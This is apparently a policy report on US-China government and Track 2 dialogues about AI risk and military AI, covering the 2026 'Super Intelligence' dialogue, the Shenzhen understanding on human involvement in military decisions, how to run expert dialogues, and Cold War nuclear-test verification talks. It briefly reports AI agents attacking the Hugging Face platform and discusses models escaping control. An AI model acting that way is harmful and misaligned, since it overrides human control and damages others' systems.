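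Meanwhile, another channel was growing. During 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held rounds of trade talks in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur, often with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng (Gandhi, 2025, *Trump may visit China in November 2026 to attend Apec Summit*). The talks covered tariffs, soybeans and the terms of a trade truce. That December, He Lifeng spoke to Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The official account of the call, as reported in Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025), covered economic cooperation and trade complaints but did not mention the risks of AI.

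Interest in official talks revived in the spring of 2026. In the weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, American and Chinese officials quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that both governments were alarmed by Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that many in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. A senior US official said that the leaders' meeting was a chance to "open up a conversation" and that the form of the channel was still undecided. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that almost no American policymakers favoured formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

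The summit set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, which the White House called the cornerstone of the agreement, according to Liu's comparison of the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*. Liu judged that AI and military technology would stay outside the Board of Trade, which appeared to be for "non-sensitive goods", and she listed no AI channel among the summit's results. The two governments therefore reopened the subject of AI in Beijing without creating a forum for it.

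### What the two governments announced in September

The forum came out of the trade talks four months later. On Sunday 20 September, in the week of Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent and He agreed to create a formal dialogue on AI with a hotline for incidents. *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, says Bessent told CNBC that he hoped the dialogue would lead to a shared understanding of the main risks. His examples were runaway agents (AI programs that act on their own) and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace, but no military uses of AI. He also said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the July attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

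China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This count left out the Geneva talks because diplomats had run them. China's foreign ministry, however, still referred to the diplomats' channel. In Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was ready to keep talking to the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which is what his ministry had called the Geneva talks. He did not mention the trade mechanism, and he again stressed the central role of the UN. The two ministries may have used different names for the same thing, but an American official could not have told from their statements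 which ministry was in charge of the subject.

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts' passages on AI.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
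| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | The same, for AI incidents |

The two versions match so closely that officials almost certainly worked from a shared draft. The most visible difference is the name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese text keeps "AI". The scope should be the same, since the Trump administration uses the new term for all AI. But outside Washington, "superintelligence" usually means a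 system far more capable than any human. If a simple target-recognition program in a drone failed, an official who did not want to discuss it could say that the program was not super intelligence and so fell outside the talks.

The difference in status is harder to interpret. In the American version the dialogue already exists, while the Chinese wording could mean the parties still had to set it up, even though China's own commerce ministry had announced a first session two days earlier. The deadlines differ only by a preposition, but an October meeting would have met the White House deadline and not the Chinese one. A December meeting would meet neither.

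Neither passage mentions armed forces, names a lead official, or defines an incident. China's summary of the presidents' conversation was no more specific on military matters. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse.

Plans for the next exchange were also mostly civilian. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time was very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specific issues in November. The commentary suggests that they define and grade serious risks, agree on how to report incidents such as a model escaping control, and place AI within wider exchanges that give more countries a voice. On 10 November Bessent described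 the American aims in a speech in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command of the technology. The point about human judgment could cover weapons, but he did not say so.

### The Shenzhen understanding

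Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, before the three-way summit with Vladimir Putin. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China had threatened countermeasures. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump as the meeting opened. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, in the Chinese account, the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

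The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

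These are three different rules. The first covers every military decision, down to which radar contact a drone should follow. The second covers only major actions but seems to apply for as long as they last. The third requires a human to take part only in the launch, so software could run the rest of the operation.

No published text shows which version the leaders meant. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, a Romanian summary of the same account, also includes the line about human control but does not mention military operations.

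Trump's own remarks only partly support Bessent. Frudd (2026), writing in The Epoch Times, quotes the president as saying that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Neither remark is about weapons, though they do mark a change from September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails at all. The White House did not answer the newspaper's request for more detail.

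The understanding therefore rests on Bessent's spoken account alone. He is a good witness because he was with Trump at the meeting, but he was also presenting the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. His account is plausible, since Xi had accepted human control over nuclear use two years earlier, and a general statement that people should make the big decisions would not have required him to give anything up. The leaders probably discussed the subject and agreed in general terms, but it would be an overstatement to say that China has made a commitment, because Beijing has published nothing that anyone could hold it to.

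Even with an agreed text, the word "major" would need a definition. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. An invasion is major by any standard, but it is less clear whether the term covers a single missile fired at a warship, a cyberattack that shuts down a port, or the boarding of a merchant vessel, although any of these could start a war. A small clash near Taiwan could be more dangerous than a large bombing campaign elsewhere.

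Another question is how often a human has to decide. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech analysis, asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. If one approval covered an operation, a general could authorise a week-long campaign and let software choose the targets. Requiring approval for each strike would meaningfully limit autonomous weapons, but neither military is likely to accept that without exceptions for defence. Warships already carry guns and missiles that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a human would react too slowly.

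"Involved" is an especially vague word, since it covers even a person who presses a button every ninety seconds. By CNN's account, the people who handled the false report about the Chinese ship in spring 2026 were also involved, and the Shenzhen rule would not have stopped them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must remain with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could trigger or prolong a war.

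The Lima statement was easier to interpret because the use of a nuclear weapon is rare and unmistakable, and in both countries top leaders make the decision. Conventional operations involve thousands of decisions by people of every rank. The US military also plans to use more autonomy, and on 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its AI and drone forces. The Pentagon would have to decide which of that command's missions count as major, and nobody has reported that it has started.

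### The exchange due by November

It is unconfirmed whether the exchange promised for November took place. The only specific date comes from a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which says the two sides had formally confirmed a meeting on the 27th and were preparing it within the trade consultation mechanism. The report cites Bessent's speech of 10 November, so it must mean 27 November. It also gives the original deadline as the fourth quarter, which is looser than either government's published wording.

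Two other meetings that month are easy to confuse with the AI dialogue. Chinese and American officials held a session of the Board of Trade by video on 13 November, but according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU abordan por videoconferencia rebajas arancelarias mutuas* (2026), they discussed tariffs, agricultural trade and other matters of common interest. The other meeting was the summit in Shenzhen, where the two presidents talked about AI. Bessent had said in September that the next AI meeting would take place in that city, but the summit seems to have been a separate event. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month.

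As of early December, neither government had confirmed that officials met on the reported date. In September, both Bessent and the Chinese commerce ministry had publicly described their talks within days. Silence this time would suggest a postponement but would not prove one, since officials could have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could announce a result or a new date.

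### Choices for anyone opening such talks

The Treasury now leads for the United States, replacing the State Department and the National Security Council, and a vice premier leads for China, replacing a foreign ministry department head. Bessent and He know each other, meet often, and can reach their presidents, and their regular trade business gives them a reason to keep meeting even when AI is not a priority. The Geneva talks had none of these advantages and did not continue after the 2024 US election.

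The drawback is that AI safety now shares a mechanism with tariffs and chips. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI talks could end too. Having foreign ministries lead would not solve this, because diplomats in Geneva could not keep chips out of the discussion either. A trade channel may even help, because Chinese negotiators can raise their complaints in a session on export controls and leave the AI session free for other topics. That works only if the two sides deliberately separate the sessions. A sensible arrangement would keep Bessent and He as sponsors and give each a deputy for AI who has no role in trade, so that the deputies could keep meeting during a tariff dispute.

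Neither a treasury secretary nor a vice premier commands any forces, however, and the two militaries have been meeting separately. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a crisis communications working group met in Washington in November. Another group discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The Shanghai talks overlapped with the Shenzhen summit, where the presidents reportedly agreed a rule for military AI. But in Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), China's defence ministry listed encounters between ships and aircraft among the subjects and did not mention AI. The officers were also still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, where such a rule would also fit.

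One officer from each side should attend whenever the AI talks touch on the use of force, with permission to report back to the military working groups. Officers have to turn a promise about military operations into orders, and if they first hear of it from a television interview, they may reasonably assume that nothing has changed. There is a case for leaving defence officials out of other sessions, because they make every subject more sensitive and add little to talks on rogue software or criminals with powerful models.

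The talks so far suggest that narrow questions work better than broad agendas. The Geneva meeting covered a broad agenda and produced nothing that either side could use, while the Lima meeting took up one question and answered it. The SI Dialogue has returned to a broad formula, "risks and benefits", and China can fairly argue that access to advanced chips is a benefit. A broad title does little harm if the first working session has a single item. Pre-release testing is a good candidate, since Bessent has proposed comparing methods and Abiri's commentary in Caixin names developers' duties before release as the next topic. A session on military AI could likewise take one case, such as a drone that fires on a ship without an order, and ask each side which human should have been able to stop it.

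A spoken understanding can be useful at the start because it is quick, spares leaders a fight with their own bureaucracies over wording, and lets both sides see how the idea is received. But it is easy to forget or deny, and the only person who described this one did so in three different ways in one interview. A written text gives officials something to cite when they ask the other side what it meant, but it does not guarantee agreement. After the May summit, both governments published the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu found that Washington meant manageable competition, while Beijing also meant respect for its core interests, above all Taiwan.

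In September the two governments published matching passages on AI under their own names, a day apart, while disagreeing about what to call the technology. The same method would work for the next summit, in Shenzhen. Each government's summary could include the same sentence on human involvement in military operations, with one example of an operation that counts as major. This would not require a treaty or a joint document.

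## Running an unofficial expert dialogue

Bessent did not define "major" or "involved" in his account of the Shenzhen understanding. Officials who tried to define them would be bargaining from the start. Experts outside government can try out a definition and drop it if it fails, without anyone having to answer for the attempt.

Three series of Track 2 talks on military AI show how to run an unofficial expert dialogue. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), in Beijing, have run a US-China dialogue since October 2019. CISS also held four China-Europe dialogues in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates armed conflicts. In a separate series, American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of their governments' AI talks in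 Geneva.

### Hosts and money

Each side needs a host institution that can invite people, get them permission to travel and vouch for the other side's guests. In a public webinar transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), CISS's deputy director Xiao Qian recalled that Brookings approached the centre's then chair, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, after Tsinghua held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum in July 2019. The two institutions hosted the first round three months later.

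A host close to its government can get officials to read the results, though its guests may be less free to speak. CISS does research on commission for China's foreign ministry and other ministries. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties than Americans on average, but advise against excluding them for that reason. A professional mediator such as the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue is skilled at running difficult meetings and has no national side to defend, but it probably has less access to defence ministries than a national think tank staffed by their former officials.

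The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private philanthropies, have paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. Government money would signal official interest, but the other side might wonder who set the agenda. Companies could provide engineers as well as money, but some of them sell to the armed forces under discussion. Guest and colleagues recommend foundations with no party affiliation and no reputation for being hard or soft on either country. They note that the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs discussed nuclear arms, lost credibility in the United States because a major donor seemed sympathetic to communism. Private donors have views too. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, used the webinar to promote his slogan "no harm to citizens", and Brookings stressed its independence when introducing him.

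### Choosing participants

Good participants follow the rules of the meeting, look beyond official positions and know the people the talks are meant to influence. The last requirement favours former officials. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, was the Pentagon's undersecretary for policy. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who attended a US-China dialogue on AI in Thailand, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, a participant says that people like them can talk to old colleagues and "debrief over a beer".

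Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, object that foreign-policy and military professionals dominate these talks. They argue that such groups drift towards geopolitics and neglect the technology, while scientists and people from industry would turn the conversation to problems they can solve. Sun Chenghao is a fellow at CISS and a member of the working group that wrote its glossary of AI terms. The group's membership list supports his criticism. Its 14 members include two retired senior colonels, a specialist in military law and several scholars of international relations. Only one, Xie Haibin of the National University of Defense Technology, is listed in an engineering department, and nobody on the list works for a company.

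Organisers have reasons besides habit for favouring former officials over technical staff. Former officials can tell which proposals a defence ministry would reject at once, and they have contacts in government to whom they can report. A laboratory engineer may know why an image classifier fails but not how a ship's crew uses its output on a night watch. Employers are also reluctant to send technical staff to meet a rival's experts, because they might reveal sensitive information.

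Engineers are better than former officials at judging whether a proposed solution would work, but worse at choosing the problem. A core of former officials and officers could therefore attend every meeting, with engineers joining for particular sessions. The China-Europe series included technology companies as well as think tanks, universities and international organisations.

Organisers also have to decide how many people to replace between rounds. People who already know each other can speak bluntly, but newcomers bring knowledge and extend the dialogue to more people. CISS handles this by keeping a pool of more than 20 Chinese experts, who meet among themselves and do not all attend every round. Organisers can also invite people from third countries. Guest and colleagues say this makes the meeting feel less like a contest, but most other countries with leading AI experts are American allies,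 so Chinese participants may feel outnumbered.

### Ground rules, venue and language

Non-attribution is standard, but organisers can choose whether to keep participants' names secret. That choice depends mostly on what participants risk at home, where colleagues may accuse them of helping an adversary or of making foreign policy without authority. A full list of names makes the results more credible. If that would put some participants at risk, organisers can compromise by naming only those who face little risk. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams published nothing about their dialogue for the first few years. The Americans who spoke to DefenseScoop about the Thailand meeting asked it not to publish the story until the talks were over.

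The venue should be neutral, easy to reach and in a country that grants visas readily. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland. Brookings and CISS met in Munich in February 2024 and February 2025, around the annual security conference, which many of the participants' government contacts attend anyway. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, credits its dinners and side conversations with much of the trust between the teams. He thinks that having met in person before the pandemic sustained them through the online rounds.

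Both Tsinghua series have averaged about two rounds a year. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that the US-China series had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Busy people would find it hard to meet more often, and with longer gaps they would have to start each round by getting reacquainted. Small working groups can continue between rounds.

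Holding the talks in English saves time but excludes good people, including older officers and engineers who rarely travel. Interpreters let everyone speak in their own language but slow the conversation, and they need to know machine learning as well as both languages. Even excellent interpreters cannot resolve differences in how the two sides define their terms. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that when Americans said "system", the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform", and for some time the two sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons. They grasped the difference only when both wrote down their definitions.

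### From a list of risks to a scenario

An agenda can start with principles, technical faults or imagined incidents. Faults make a better opening than principles, which are easy to agree on and commit nobody to much. Before the early Brookings-Tsinghua rounds, each team wrote memos on several topics, and Meserole thought the ones on how AI fails were the most valuable. He argued that if each side believes the other does not understand the dangers, each has a reason to cut corners on safety and rush its own systems into service. The memos removed that reason, at least among the people who read them, but they could not show that either country's armed forces understood the same dangers.

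The China-Europe series moved from general risks to specific scenarios. Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) says the experts first sorted the risks into four groups: technical weaknesses, human overreliance, errors in real operations, and damage to stability between states. They then discussed two scenarios before turning to confidence-building measures. One scenario concerned AI-enabled weapons in a land conflict and raised the question of whether the algorithm, the operator or the supervising commander was responsible for unintended harm. In the other, a decision-support system misidentified a civilian vessel at sea.

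The summary of the maritime scenario lists the participants' concerns but not the plot. A facilitator could supply one in which, at night in disputed waters, a frigate's software labels a wooden fishing boat as a missile boat.

- **The data.** The developer trained the software on pictures of large merchant ships and warships, with few fishing boats from that coast. The group asks what the navy should have tested before it sent the system there.
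- **The officer.** The screen shows a confident label and a recommendation to fire. The officer has four minutes and no way of knowing that the software has rarely seen such a boat. The group discusses whether he should need a second source, such as a camera image that he judges himself.
- **The other agency.** The coastguard of the frigate's own country has a record of the boat but no agreed way to pass it to the navy in time.
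- **The other country.** The frigate fires, and the boat's home state sends a patrol ship. Someone now has to call someone, and the group has to decide who, on which line, and with what evidence that the shot was a mistake.

An engineer can contribute most on the data, a naval officer on the decision to fire, and a diplomat on the call. Only the call needs a foreign partner. Each navy can adopt the remedies for the other two stages on its own, which may surprise a group that came to draft an international agreement.

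The published proposals are vaguer than the scenarios. They recommend first addressing technical risks such as bias and unreliability, then expanding the exchange of information about incidents. They also suggest slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages, but not by how much or in which operations. In the maritime case, the experts had identified a lack of standard procedures for communication between agencies and countries. A draft procedure would have been more useful to a navy than general advice to strengthen risk prevention.

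The series behind the Thailand meeting made more progress by working through a single imagined incident. In one exercise, a weapon belonging to one of two fictional countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", killed a pilot from the other, and the country that owned the weapon had to show that an algorithm was to blame. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that the players quickly realized nobwould believe this unless the country had already done a great deal of safety work. He called the exercise an eye-opener for the Chinese, who had preferred to discuss broad principles. No Chinese participant gave a view, so this is only an American account of what they learned.

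The exercise raised the question of how China and the United States could each trust that the other had found the fault in a failed weapon and kept the weapon out of service until it was fixed. Neither would let the other's investigators examine it. The group began to draft standards for such investigations as part of its guidelines on testing, which the American side hoped to settle in Thailand. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, later published model testing practices from nearly two years of Track 2 talks among American, Chinese and international delegations. These were probably the same talks, but DefenseScoop does not name the hosts.

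Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the Brookings-Tsinghua scenarios, made sure that either the United States or China could have been at fault. When the teams met in person, she mixed them, so that Americans and Chinese had to handle a crisis together. The two sides also took turns writing the scenarios, and the differences between them showed what each side feared most. Her first set included AI and nuclear use, and the group turned out to be ready for those topics.

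Scenarios written this way also answer an objection to making military AI the subject of talks. Guest and colleagues advise organisers of talks on advanced AI in general not to dwell on military uses, because national security encourages people to think that one side's gain is the other's loss. A series on military AI has to discuss those uses, but it can choose accidents that neither side would want.

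Schneider reframed the discussion of artificial general intelligence in a similar way. The American and Chinese experts disagreed about whether current methods would lead to it, and the Chinese experts also disagreed among themselves. She proposed asking instead when leaders would *believe* a system was capable enough to take over large strategic decisions, a question a group can examine without first resolving the scientific disagreement.

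### Building a glossary

The Brookings and CISS teams decided early on that they needed a glossary, because neither could be sure what the other meant. Xiao Qian said the nuclear glossary of the five recognised nuclear powers had encouraged them. If five governments could agree on such sensitive terms after years of difficult talks, two groups of scholars could attempt it for AI.

The two sides began by proposing terms for AI risks and choosing which to define. At the February 2025 round, they proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Each team writes its own definitions, using government documents where it can. The Americans draw on Pentagon directives, and the Chinese on military dictionaries, national standards and position papers. The teams then compare the entries, ask each other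 about the differences and publish separately.

The teams kept their entries separate instead of merging them into one agreed text. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they deliberately avoided a lowest common denominator. An agreed definition can go straight into an accord, but experts may reach it by choosing words loose enough to hide their disagreement. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the terminology group, told the webinar that the aim was to understand why the two sides define things differently.

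The dialogue produced two glossaries, one American and one Chinese. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) correctly pointed out that the two sides had not finalised a mutually agreed glossary, whereas China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called the results a "shared glossary". The American entries below come from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the team has since expanded. The Chinese entries come from Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), except "loss of control", which comes from its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

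| Term | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | Either "acceptable" or "unacceptable"; the unacceptable kind is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve |
| Meaningful human control | People decide consciously, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and use a tested weapon that they are trained for | Not an official military term; people confirm at critical points, such as before a strike |
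| Controllability | Ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output | Also called "human control"; human judgment from research through to use, with the ability to suspend or end what the system does |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee the system | The system does not meet the goals people intended, or people cannot oversee it and intervene; one form is extremists learning from AI how to make weapons of mass destruction |

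A drone that picks its own targets but has a working off switch is an autonomous weapon by the American definition. China could call the same drone acceptable if it stayed under human control and obeyed the laws of war. A ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons would cover very little, because few armies want a weapon they cannot stop.

"Human control" causes confusion because both languages use it to mean several things. The Pentagon mostly avoids the phrase and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In ordinary Chinese, according to the CISS entry on "loss of control", the word for control (控制, *kongzhi*) means being in charge of something and keeping it within bounds. The Chinese glossary also equates human control with controllability, which covers a system's whole life from research onwards. A Chinese official could therefore honestly say that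 a weapon is under human control because people supervised its design and can shut it down, while an American listener might understand that a person approves every shot. Xi's statement to Trump that AI should remain under human control could be read either way.

Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote that entry, suggests borrowing two tests that international law uses to decide whether a state controls an armed group. *Overall control* means that the state organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as supporting it. *Effective control* requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Under the Shenzhen understanding, the first test would require a person only to plan the campaign, while the second would require a person to order each strike. Officials could choose between these tests more easily than argue about what "involved" means.

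The Chinese idea of "loss of control" is broader than the American one. It could include an ordinary malfunction or a terrorist's use of a chatbot, while the American entry is about systems that people can no longer direct or oversee. If the two governments agreed to warn each other about any loss of control, they might expect warnings about quite different events.

### What to publish

Organizers of a dialogue series can publish nothing, list points of agreement, publish parallel texts or let members sign essays under their own names. Publishing nothing suits the early rounds, when a leak could end the talks. By April 2024, Brookings was ready to list its group's points of agreement. The group agreed that the use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with the legal duties to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, that these weapons should operate under appropriate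 human oversight, and that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed the point about nuclear weapons seven months later.

Signed essays can go further, because no delegation has to approve every word. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson models a crisis that begins with a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI-enabled system. The system's action harms a state, which responds, possibly with AI-enabled systems of its own. She suggests that governments choose which dangers to tackle first by their risk, the number of foreseeable scenarios, or how soon the technology will be ready. She does not claim that any of the three is best, because nobody has enough data to calculate the probability of such crises.

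Three other members of the dialogue reply to her in the same publication. Kahl lists measures that governments could explore, including:

- a common classification of failures and incidents;
- notice of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other AI-enabled systems;
- a person's explicit approval before any weapon is used in routine encounters between the two armed forces;
- a pledge not to fake each other's official messages with AI;
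- a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and control.

Sun Chenghao asks for systematic records of errors and warns that a human "in the loop" often does little more than give formal approval. He also proposes advance notice of deployments and agreed bans on some military uses. Xiao Qian is more cautious. She sees the two countries in a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Kahl offers his measures partly as a way to build trust, but if trust must come first, most of them will have to wait. Officials need to know about this disagreement, which a joint statement would probably have hidden.

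The Chinese side has since suggested work for future rounds. In the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun advises governments to first build on the principles they already share rather than rush into substantive military talks. He would like to extend human control from nuclear weapons to other powerful strategic systems, and proposes that Track 2 groups start by defining which systems to include.

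### Signs that a series is failing

Set speeches are the easiest sign of trouble to spot. Participants answer the other government's last statement and ignore the person who has just spoken. A facilitator can interrupt this by pointing it out to the group. Guest and colleagues cite a meeting at which each side thought its own politics messy and the other's orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. Hearing this said aloud broke the deadlock. It can also help to give the question to a few people who share a profession, as another Track 2 process did with Indian and Pakistani submariners.

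If a group's membership never changes, its members may come to agree with each other too easily. Organisers can test for this by inviting someone who distrusts the other country and seeing whether the group's conclusions hold up. Specialist working groups can bring in new members gently. Dong Ting, for example, joined the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue in 2023 through the terminology group.

Without engineers, participants can end up arguing about numbers that nobody has defined. In the series that met in Thailand, a discussion of acceptable error rates became tense when a Chinese participant proposed a "75% safety level" and asked whether that would mean one dead American. The former US official who recounted this was not sure whether it was a joke. An engineer would have asked straight away what counted as an error, over how many uses and in what conditions, because the figure was meaningless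 without those details.

Some series produce sensible papers that no official reads. Before each round, the organisers should be able to name someone in each government who wants the result. The American team met Pentagon policy and technology officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The China-Europe summary recommends inviting officials from defence and foreign ministries as observers. Officials would then hear the work directly, but experts may start performing for them, and their presence brings the meeting close to Track 1.5. Separate briefings before and after the meeting avoid that problem, as long as both governments offer them.

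The last danger is that participants give away something useful, such as how to build a more capable system. *Topics for Track IIs* warns that they may also disclose how advanced their country's offensive AI is. The paper comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that also published the guide for organisers. The former official who went to Thailand assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans, but did not mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence would carry the Americans' message faster.

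That attitude is reasonable for policy and intentions but dangerous for technical faults. An expert who explains which paint pattern makes a recognition system miss a tank tells the other side how to hide its tanks. Organisers can ban technical specifics, have participants clear their papers at home, and build scenarios around fictional equipment or failures that are already public. The fishing boat scenario, for example, does not require anyone to name a real sensor.

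## How technical consultations worked for nuclear tests, chemical weapons and biological weapons

Participants can discuss procedures using an invented incident, but some questions between governments require measurements, such as whether the other side has exploded a bomb underground or whether a pesticide plant is also making nerve gas. From the 1950s onwards, governments sent scientists to work out together how to answer such questions. The seismologists' work led to a worldwide monitoring network, and the chemists' work helped to create an international inspectorate. In biology, the experts' work led to a draft agreement that collapsed in 2001.

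This difference depended much less on scientific skill than on what governments asked the scientists, what instruments could detect, and what companies and armies were afraid to reveal.

### The Conference of Experts, 1958

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout had turned many people against nuclear testing. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing first and set up controls later, while the United States wanted the controls first. In April 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused because he considered a ban a political matter, then agreed in May.

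The two governments expected different things from the meeting. Eisenhower had called such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect" (Richards and Zavales 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). The Soviet government took this to mean that a treaty would follow and the experts would settle the details, whereas the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. The American delegation consisted of physicists, with three fairly junior diplomats as observers, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

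Scientists from eight countries, four from each bloc, met in Geneva from 1 July until late August, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. They soon agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal tests in the air, and underwater sound would reveal tests in the ocean. Underground tests were harder to detect, because only seismic waves could reveal them and thousands of earthquakes produce similar waves. The experts had data from just one contained underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT).

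The only method they accepted for telling a bomb from an earthquake was to check which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards, so every distant station should first record an upward movement. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations should first record a downward movement. Western experts pointed out that a cheat could reverse the reading at most stations by switching a few wires, so they refused to rely on stations run only by the country under suspicion.

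The number of control posts depended on how small an explosion the network had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten on ships, which he expected to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his plan. It did not settle what to do about the events the system could not identify, which the experts put at between 20 and 100 a year. The West wanted each one inspected, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

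The agreement on the network lasted little more than four months. In January 1959 the American negotiator told Tsarapkin that new underground tests in Nevada, the Hardtack II series, showed the network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

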